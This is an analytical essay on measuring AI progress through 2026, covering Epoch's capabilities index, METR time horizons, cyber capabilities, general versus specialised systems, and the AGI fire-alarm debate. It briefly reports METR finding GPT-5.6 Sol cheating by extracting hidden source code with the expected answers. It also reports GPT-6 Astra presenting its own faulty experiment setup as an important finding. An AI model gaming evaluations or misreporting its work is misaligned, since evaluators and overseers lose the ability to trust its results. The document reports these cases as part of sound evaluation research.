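The research group Epoch AI combines the results of about 40 tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assumes that each model has a single general ability C, and that each test has a difficulty D and a steepness a. A model's expected score on a test is then

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and the steepness determines how fast scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best reproduce all the known scores. For two invented tests with a steepness of 0.2, the formula gives:

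| Model's ability | Score on a test of difficulty 130 | Score on a test of difficulty 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

The easier test distinguishes among weaker models, and the harder test among stronger ones. A model at 140 gets an informative score on both, so its results link them. With enough overlaps, the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even if no single test gives an informative score for both.

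Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It intends equal differences to mean equal progress, so going from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as going from 100 to 110. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130.

A single score is a fair summary only if abilities tend to rise together. Epoch AI also calculates its index for separate fields, which gives some indication of how much abilities differ. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead in software engineering. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's two fields equals only about five months of progress.

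This is only weak evidence against the idea of a missing piece, because the index covers only abilities that someone has built a test for. Scores could rise for years while models still lacked, for example, the ability to keep learning after training. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models at the top of the index still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

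### A faster line since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looks for changes in the pace of progress on four measures: the index, METR's time horizons, a combined score from several mathematics tests, and a score from WeirdML, a set of programming tasks with tight restrictions.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and all other models. The fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, as capability does in the simple model of AI research when r is above 1.

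A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better, even if it is useless for prediction. The researchers therefore fitted each curve only to models released before a certain date and measured its error on models released in the following six months. Then they moved the date forward and repeated the test. They also varied which models they included, such as only those that set a record, and checked whether leaving out a few results would change which curve did best.

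Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. For these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on any one measure, several curves that keep accelerating predicted progress about as well. The data clearly fit a change of pace better than a single straight line, but they don't show whether the pace changed once or is still rising.

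Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, and a single straight line predicted the scores best. One possible reason is that developers have not concentrated on training models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code for each task and no outside tools. Another is a lack of data, since the scores go back only about a year before the first reasoning models appeared.

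The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, which developers have targeted and where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. If so, the acceleration is narrower than a "general capability" index suggests.

In September, Epoch AI updated the analysis for the index. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best other models had gained 6. OpenAI's o1-mini was the first reasoning model to set a record. It scored 136.6, twelve weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the previous record of 130. At 6 points a year, that 6.6-point gain would have taken about thirteen months, so the discontinuity was about ten months by AI Impacts' formula.

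After that, records followed the new line closely:

| Release | Model | Score | Value on the line | Months ahead (+) or behind (−) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 152.4 | −1.8 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.4 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |

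All 13 models that set records in this period were less than two months ahead of or behind the line. The fit is close partly because Epoch AI drew the line through these same models. Still, a straight line would have fitted badly if progress had come in a few large jumps.

The last column gives a model's distance from the line in months, which is the distance in points divided by the line's yearly gain and multiplied by twelve. A model 8 points above the line is about 7 months ahead if the line rises 14 points a year, and 16 months ahead if it rises 6. When progress is faster, a jump of a given size therefore equals fewer months, although it may matter just as much to anyone who has to deal with the model.

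### Longer tasks

Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Wiblin puts the doubling time at seven months until mid-2024 and four months since. That raises yearly growth from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of eight.

METR published new results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could finish tasks that take a person nearly five hours. A 40-hour week is about eight times as long, which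 means three doublings in at most a year, roughly what the trend of doubling every four months predicted.

The index and the time horizons also agree fairly well. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, a gain of 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months.

Some doublings of AI time horizons are harder than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models would have seemed to improve abruptly while their horizons were in this easier range. This cannot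 explain the latest doublings, because horizons are now far beyond 30 minutes.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts, so a change in how they are scored could produce an apparent jump or hide a real one.

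A model's 50% time horizon doesn't show whether its failures share a cause. Wiblin relays a rule of thumb from METR that, at the limit of its horizon, a model completes about a third of tasks every time, another third some of the time, and the rest never. The tasks it never completes could all require the same missing ability, or the model could fail each one for a different reason. A sudden improvement would be much more likely in the first case.

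### The jump in hacking ability

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Security researchers have documented this jump in unusual detail. The company gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own programs.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security tests into a separate index. Most of them measure skill at exploiting flaws, which means working out how to use them, for example to run one's own code on somebody else's computer. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

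At first, some people thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, partly because some of the published results came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on many of the existing tests, so the gap between them looked smaller than it was until researchers released harder ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished it. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The success rate for the full attack therefore rose from zero to 30%, while the average number of steps completed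 rose by about 38%. Opus 4.6 had come out two months earlier, so a model that could do half of the attack was already in public use. That fits Christiano's view, though two months left little time to react.

It is less clear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer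 false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

The jump in general ability was smaller. Wiblin says that on Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview brought six months of progress in three, and the company's models then returned to the old rate of improvement over the next two months. He thinks the model's size may explain this, since it is rumoured to be about five times as large as its predecessors. A company that trains a very large model earlier than usual gets some of its future gains early, and progress then continues at the normal pace from a higher level. However, METR later found that Anthropic's models had improved nearly twice as fast over the whole year, so two months may have been too short to judge.

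### The autumn of 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 174 on the index. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, extended from June, gives 168 for that date. The six-point gap equals about five months of progress along that line, and is more than twice as large as the gap for any of the 13 earlier record-holders. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump notable but caution that it is a single data point.

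There are other reasons to be careful. Epoch AI's calculation allowed for some scatter around the line, and the upper end of its 90% range for that week was also 174. Scores also shift as new results come in, because Epoch AI estimates them all together. In Lee's analysis, Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra's score had risen to 169 by November, and Fable 5.1's was 166 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November, which moved the scores of stronger models by about another point on average. If the upper end of the scale has drifted up by 2 points since Epoch AI drew the line, Fable 5.2 was only three or four months ahead.

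The autumn's mathematical results are harder to compare with a trend, because an open problem is either solved or not. But progress on the Riemann hypothesis can be roughly measured by the share of zeros proved to lie on the critical line. That share had risen by an average of about a quarter of a percentage point a year since 1859. The two results found with Claude in 2026 added the remaining 58.4 points, which would have taken more than 230 years at the earlier rate.

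AI Impacts would class a jump of that size as large but hardly as robust, because progress on such problems comes in rare and irregular steps. It is also a jump in what mathematicians know, which can happen without a jump in AI ability. If models improve steadily, they will at some point become good enough to solve a given famous problem, and they may solve others of similar difficulty within weeks.

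The index shows no comparable break in mathematical ability. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record, but it was only 4 points above the model's overall score, a gap equal to between three and four months of progress. FrontierMath could hardly have registered a bigger leap, because Fable 5 had already solved most of its hardest problems in June. The proofs may have resulted from the faster progress in mathematics that Epoch AI had already found by April. A further acceleration in the autumn, which the available scores cannot rule out, would also explain them.

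### Smooth on which scale?

Comparisons of this kind assume that equal distances on a scale represent equal gains in ability. Physical theory gives good reason to treat the step from 10 to 20 degrees as equal to the step from 20 to 30, but there is no comparable theory for AI ability. The spacing of models on Epoch AI's index depends on the formula's assumption that scores on every test rise along a curve of the same basic shape. Other curves could fit the results about as well and would space the models differently.

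Time horizons have a familiar unit, but the size of an advance still depends on the scale used. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks later. That update added more minutes than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, yet it amounted to 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress at the recent rate. The description in doublings is much easier to believe, but the data don't show that it is the correct one.

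The choice of measure affects whether progress looks explosive. Since late 2024, the index has risen in a straight line while time horizons have grown exponentially, yet the two largely track each other. The exponential growth may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. If a slightly harder task takes a person several times as long, AI whose ability rises steadily will complete tasks whose length grows exponentially.

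The tests also changed at about the time reasoning models appeared, when researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suit such models. METR's measure combines very short tasks with longer ones, and models were moving from the short tasks to the longer ones at around the same time. If the newer tests and longer tasks are more sensitive to small differences in ability, both measures would have bent upward in 2024 even if ability had kept rising at a constant rate. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than it appears.

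Some comparisons stay the same however the scale is stretched, including the order of the models and the dates on which different developers reached a given level. For example, Mantell and Stewart report that in October the best open-weight model scored about as well on security tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. One could measure any jump in the same way, by counting the months until other developers match it. This avoids drawing a trend line through doubtful units, but the jump can be measured only after the others have caught up.

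## How specialised and general systems have compared

The Epoch Capabilities Index can rank language models because they are all scored on the same tests. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 could not have been scored on most of those tests, yet both were among the strongest AI systems of their time. The claim that AI stays weak until it is general therefore needs to be checked separately on narrow systems like these and on broad models that still lack some abilities.

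### What AlphaGo and AlphaFold foretold

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes, by a wide margin, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Each system was extremely strong in one field but useless outside it.

Nobody could have predicted from the success of AlphaGo or AlphaFold 2 when general systems would arrive. The first broad models, such as GPT-3, came from work on predicting text, which did not depend on strength at Go. The two systems' methods were more informative than their scores, because general systems have used similar ones. AlphaGo improved through reinforcement learning, which developers used eight years later to turn language models into reasoning models. AlphaFold 2 relied heavily on attention, as transformers do.

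AlphaGo's successors also showed that a more general method can beat a more specialised one. According to DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaZero, the program won 60 of 100 Go games against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program built only for Go. AlphaZero used the same algorithm to learn chess and shogi, but each game needed its own trained network, so it was a general method for producing narrow systems.

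### General models against specialised ones

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which OpenAI published in 2025, directly compares a specialised system with a general one. The specialised system, o1-ioi, was a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 trained further on programming. OpenAI entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Following a strategy designed by engineers, it split each problem into parts, generated thousands of candidate programs, and used tests to choose which ones to submit. A later general model, o3, tackled the same problems without a strategy designed by people.

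| System | Submissions allowed per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. OpenAI's researchers noticed that o3 had developed its own way to check its solutions. It wrote a slow but simple program and compared that program's answers with those from its faster one.

Specialising improved performance, but by less than the next generation of general model did. On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, the general model o1 had a rating of 1673. The specialised o1-ioi, from the same generation, reached 2214 with tuning and its full designed strategy, a gain of about 540 points. The next general model, o3, reached 2724, another 510 points higher, though it also had more training. OpenAI announced o3 only three months after the first o1 models came out.

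General systems also overtook specialised ones in mathematics, but over a longer period. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. In 2025 general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points on that year's problems, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. By September 2026, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark, according to the company.

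General models have since moved into research. A mathematician and Claude jointly proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, but Claude had already produced a partial result without mathematical guidance. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how Anthropic obtained that result, on the zeros of the zeta function, in August. A staff member with no mathematical training asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to the model. Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty helper agents.

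Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran an experiment at Purdue University. They gave ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. These general agents succeeded where the researchers' own earlier tools had failed. The researchers have found no major scientific error in the part of the work they have checked, but they expect checking everything to take months, so nobody yet knows how much of it is new or important.

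Specialised systems have remained more competitive in biology. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five target molecules, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. Specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the general models did not achieve this alone. In 2024 Google DeepMind had reported success rates of 9% to 88%, depending on the target, for its specialised system AlphaProteo. The figures are hard to compare because the targets differed, but they give no sign that the general models have overtaken specialised ones.

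Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. Biologists use the language models for tasks such as reading literature, writing and programming. A general model that can operate a computer can also run specialised programs itself. Narrow tools then make the general model more capable, so it matters less whether the model could match them unaided.

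### Strong on tests, below standard at work

Paid work often lacks the clear instructions and definite answers of contest problems. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

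Steady growth in ability could produce a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months. GPT-5, with 150 points on Epoch AI's index, completed 1.7% of the projects in 2025, and Fable 5.2 has 174 points. A curve of the index's usual shape, drawn through these two models, predicts 25% for Astra, which had 169 points by November. This is close to the measured figure. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the agents' tools also improved, but a sudden gain in ability between models is not needed to explain the results.

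Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The researchers graded the output with the checklists they would use for an employee, on which 100% means that AI could take over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%. Every piece of work would have had to be revised or rejected.

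The errors were often errors of judgement. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and asked to make one in that style, but it included too much information to communicate anything well.

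Hong found a similar result in a second round in November, when none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the capabilities index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

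A model could score 65% or even 82% without finishing a single task. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. With an 82% chance, it would do so about 14% of the time. The test also leaves out some of what AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove each task that a model masters, models will always fail the remaining tasks, even as people hand AI more and more of their work.

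The standard is also higher than most definitions of AGI require. Epoch AI hires skilled specialists, and most adults would presumably fail at several of these tasks. A model can perform worse than a good employee in each role and still outperform the typical person in all of them.

### Learning from experience

Employees also get better at a job by doing it, and proponents of the missing-piece argument often say language models lack this ability. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) presented EBR-bench, a test of this ability. Models repeatedly play the opening of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness and can reach up to 21 objectives. The models can keep notes between playthroughs, but their parameters do not change.

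The models did not improve over up to 30 playthroughs, and their scores stayed far below an expert human's 20. The game has a mechanic called fatigue, which uses up the player's cards and ends the day early. An expert took about 0.6 units of fatigue per round, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1, and random play took 3.5. The models also tried few different decks, although they could use most of their playthroughs to explore. An expert's written advice gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

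Scores rose sharply when Astra arrived in September. It scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's profile page for one of the benchmark's developers. Astra had found a way to use one card to avoid much of the fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the same card, but not in this way. The best of the human players Epoch AI recruited for comparison had also found the trick.

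In this small, clear case, finding one missing idea made a score jump. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning, not the discovery of a single trick. Several other leading models scored about the same without the card.

More recent results come from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, where the best models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the top human, who reached all 21 objectives. The human scores come from 13 people who finished the study, each of whom had up to 60 hours to learn the game.

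Epoch AI measures learning separately from skill by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it has only two. At the end of July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Opus 5.5 gained more from its own notes than the July models had gained from an expert's advice, though Epoch AI had changed the prompts and other details in between.

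Learning from notes is limited. An outside audit of the original version found that models' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Models must also summarise their work whenever the text gets too long, so they can lose details that a person would remember. Even so, this weak version came first and has begun to improve. If continual learning is what general AI still requires, part of it is arriving gradually and in public. A method that let models update their parameters could still bring a jump, but a smaller one, because notes already provide some of the same benefit.

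Models did better in shorter games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline, so it was not simply trying everything. But its score depended heavily on its tools. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with a more powerful set-up that also let it write and run its own code. This 37-point gain required no further training, so outsiders who saw only the standard test would have underrated Astra, and anyone who gave it better tools would have seen a jump.

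### Whether narrow to general is one scale

Chess engines, AlphaFold and Astra have very different strengths, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that such systems do not belong on a single line from narrow to general. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. Every system has this ability to some degree, but none has it completely. Reducing it to one number would require dividing all possible tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts, and there is no neutral way to do either.

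Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in managing people, while another scores 60 in both. With equal weights, they tie at 60. The first system leads 72 to 60 if mathematics counts for 70% of the total, but trails 48 to 60 if it counts for 30%. Each choice of weights would give a different date for AI reaching human level.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using humans as the standard. People learn language easily but find abstract logic hard, have a small working memory, and cannot function in most of the universe. They call an intelligence "familiar" if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern and "strange" otherwise. They expect AI to be strange, combining superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make.

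The philosopher Susan Schneider describes "savant" systems that far exceed people in some areas and fall far below them in others. She argues that AI could become superintelligent without first matching a normal human at ordinary tasks. If so, AI might never go through a humanlike stage, and people waiting for one could miss a very powerful system.

Neither a ridiculous error nor an excellent result on one kind of test proves whether a system has general intelligence. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but these tests may not predict a machine's other abilities as they do a person's.

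The argument is a strong objection to giving a precise date for AGI, but a weaker one to ranking systems that differ greatly. Astra does better than GPT-3 at practically everything, so it ranks higher under any reasonable choice of weights. Scores on many tests also rise together closely enough for Epoch AI's single index to be useful, but the index can miss large differences, such as the 17-point gap on office work between two models that tie on it.

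Rejecting the single scale does not rule out abrupt change. A job requires a particular set of abilities, and a system may suddenly become able to do it when it gains the last of them. But each kind of work would then have its own threshold, and there would be no reason to expect a system to cross them all together.

### Whether today's systems are general

Some people think AI has already passed the threshold. Latent Space reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that AGI was here. The best argument for this view is AI's breadth. The same model can solve research-level mathematics, learn unfamiliar games and operate a computer, and agents with no special preparation can do theoretical research in several sciences. AI's remaining failures may be the strange gaps that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect in any non-human intelligence. If so, AI became general without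 the abrupt rise in power that Ruthenis expected to follow.

Calling an AI "general" means less if it cannot do ordinary office work to an employer's standard. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, sets the limited test that an AI should be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it. Asked to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year, the model screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments, and designed a service that tells equipment salespeople about planned projects. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of business students. But he stopped the experiment before the business opened, so it did not show whether the model could run one. Running a business is close to the standard Byrnes sets for AGI.

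Others think AI is not yet general but is getting there step by step. The freelance results, the gains from note-taking and the handover of chart-making at Epoch AI all fit this view. So does progress on Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy game that the best models could barely beat in spring 2026. By October they won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. On this view, AI will meet the required standard for one task after another, and people will hand over each task as it does. Both this view and the capabilities index have the weakness of relying on existing tests.

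The remaining possibility is that the systems are strong but lack a decisive ability. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. This suggests that models are much worse at inventing methods than at solving stated problems. However, this is only one comparison, and it is with a published success that most human attempts to invent a training technique presumably fall short of too.

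The systems' poor judgement of their own work is a better candidate for a shared weakness, because it recurs in different settings. Astra mistook its own faulty set-up for a discovery, and the models in Epoch AI's November test rated their own output above better human work. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famous university literature course. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but found none of them itself.

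Better judgement alone could have a large effect. If a model produced acceptable work in 40% of its attempts and could reliably recognise it, five independent attempts would give it a 92% chance of success. But attempts at the same task are seldom independent. By METR's rule of thumb, a model will fail about a third of the tasks at the limit of its time horizon however often it tries. Perfect judgement would then raise its success rate on those tasks from about half to at most two thirds.

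Gusev and Bernal Neira also caution that a measured limitation is evidence about one model on one date, and that later models have usually overcome such limitations within months. For example, EBR-bench originally found that models do not learn from practice, but that finding was out of date by October. The case that one missing ability is decisive would be stronger if one weakness persisted through several generations of models while the others disappeared. Models' ability to judge their own work has not yet been tested across that many generations, and Fable 5.2's 17-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that at least some of the shortfall at office work is closing gradually.

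## What warning signs to expect

The warning signs of general AI depend on how it arrives. The table compares four ways it could arrive. The times in the last column are rough inferences, because nobody has yet seen general AI arrive.

| Hypothesis | What comes first | Who could see it | How long before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | Slightly weaker systems that people already pay for | Everybody | Years |
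| Missing part | A broad system that keeps failing in one way, then perhaps a poor version of the missing ability | Developers and outside testers | Months or years, but no time if the first version works well |
| New paradigm | Experiments on toy problems and a few niche products | A few specialists | Two years at most by Byrnes's estimate, possibly none |
| Feedback | AI doing more of the work of AI research, and models improving faster | Staff at the leading companies and any auditors they let in | Perhaps a year or two |

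Gradual progress in AI should raise AI companies' sales long before it affects the wider economy. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, but AI had not yet had large effects on output or employment. Christiano's sign, a doubling of world output within four years, will probably appear well after customers know about powerful AI.

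If AI systems lack only one part needed for general AI, a persistent weakness shows people what to watch, but not when somebody will fix it. A poor first version of that part, such as the notes that models now keep in place of real continual learning, is a better warning sign.

Anthropic has published one sign that AI is contributing to its own development. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, up from a few percent before early 2025, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Sarma and colleagues regard the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They think the leading companies can measure it best but may not want to share the results with competitors. Measuring it also takes time. METR's assessment of Anthropic looked back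 over a year of faster progress, and if such gains compound, a year could be most of the available warning time.

### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that people who plan to wait for a warning sign are wrong to assume they will agree on it when it comes.

Yudkowsky expected many signs that AGI was approaching, but no event that would work like a fire alarm. His argument begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Five of eight groups of three neither left nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. In later versions, 75% of students who were alone reacted, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to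 look frightened, so they try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and everyone sees calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but once it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Even leading experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright predicted in 1901 that nobody would fly under power for another fifty years, but he and his brother did it in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he oversaw the first one three years later. People who cannot see how to do something tend to call it distant, whether it is fifty years away or two. A breakthrough also depends on what the best-informed group knows, and most experts are not in that group.

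Experts also tend to judge the future by how hard their work is with today's tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years pass before one graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could once barely do with neural networks. The most common answer was five.

At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named scoring 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50% and 60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%. That was still below 80%, but the researchers' hesitation suggested to Yudkowsky that their confidence about AGI did not come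 from any detailed model of progress.

A survey of 352 researchers gave similar evidence. Those asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a median answer of 121 years, while those asked about every task gave 44. A reader suggested that the first group may have chosen such a late date to stay consistent with the dates they had already estimated for several particular occupations, which would reflect less badly on them.

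Finally, people can explain away any achievement. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, researchers learned more about how easy chess is than about how close AGI was. AlphaGo used more general methods, and Yudkowsky took it more seriously. But he pointed out that nobody has watched a thousand Earths develop AI, so nobody knows whether winning at Go usually comes ten years before AGI.

### Whether people need an alarm

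Grace (2021) replied that even fires seldom have a fire alarm of this kind. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a person sitting among actors stayed in the room even though a real alarm was also ringing. She also describes a 1979 fire in a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in its restaurant. Some accounts suggest that they did not want to leave before paying, though she is unsure how good the evidence is.

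Grace accepts that embarrassment makes people too slow to react to danger, but she thinks they do eventually react. Usually evidence accumulates, discussion spreads, and a few people risk looking silly, which makes it easier for others to follow. Societies acted on the ozone hole and nuclear weapons without any single moment when worrying about them became respectable. She adds that a real fire alarm may help partly because it is objective. People who leave the building can point to the alarm instead of defending their own judgement that they smelled smoke. A published test result could give people worried about AI similar objective support.

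Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. Governments could likewise choose a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone and rehearse what to do when a system reaches it.

Events since then fit Grace's account fairly well. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about that summer, and he called for slower progress. Concern had become respectable at the top of the industry through years of accumulating evidence, without one decisive event. But Yudkowsky was right that the signs would remain arguable, since people still disagree about whether current systems are general. He also expected that saying AGI was ten years away would become acceptable only very shortly before it arrived. Sarma and colleagues report that some company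 leaders now expect it within one to four years. Either people became willing to make such predictions earlier than he expected, or AGI is close.

### Recognising a weak general system

Even an agreed warning sign is useful only if people can detect it. Ruthenis's 2023 essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* predicted a sharp discontinuity at AGI. In the discussion that followed, Ruthenis said there would be no warning signs, because a weak general system behaves like a strong one that is not yet general.

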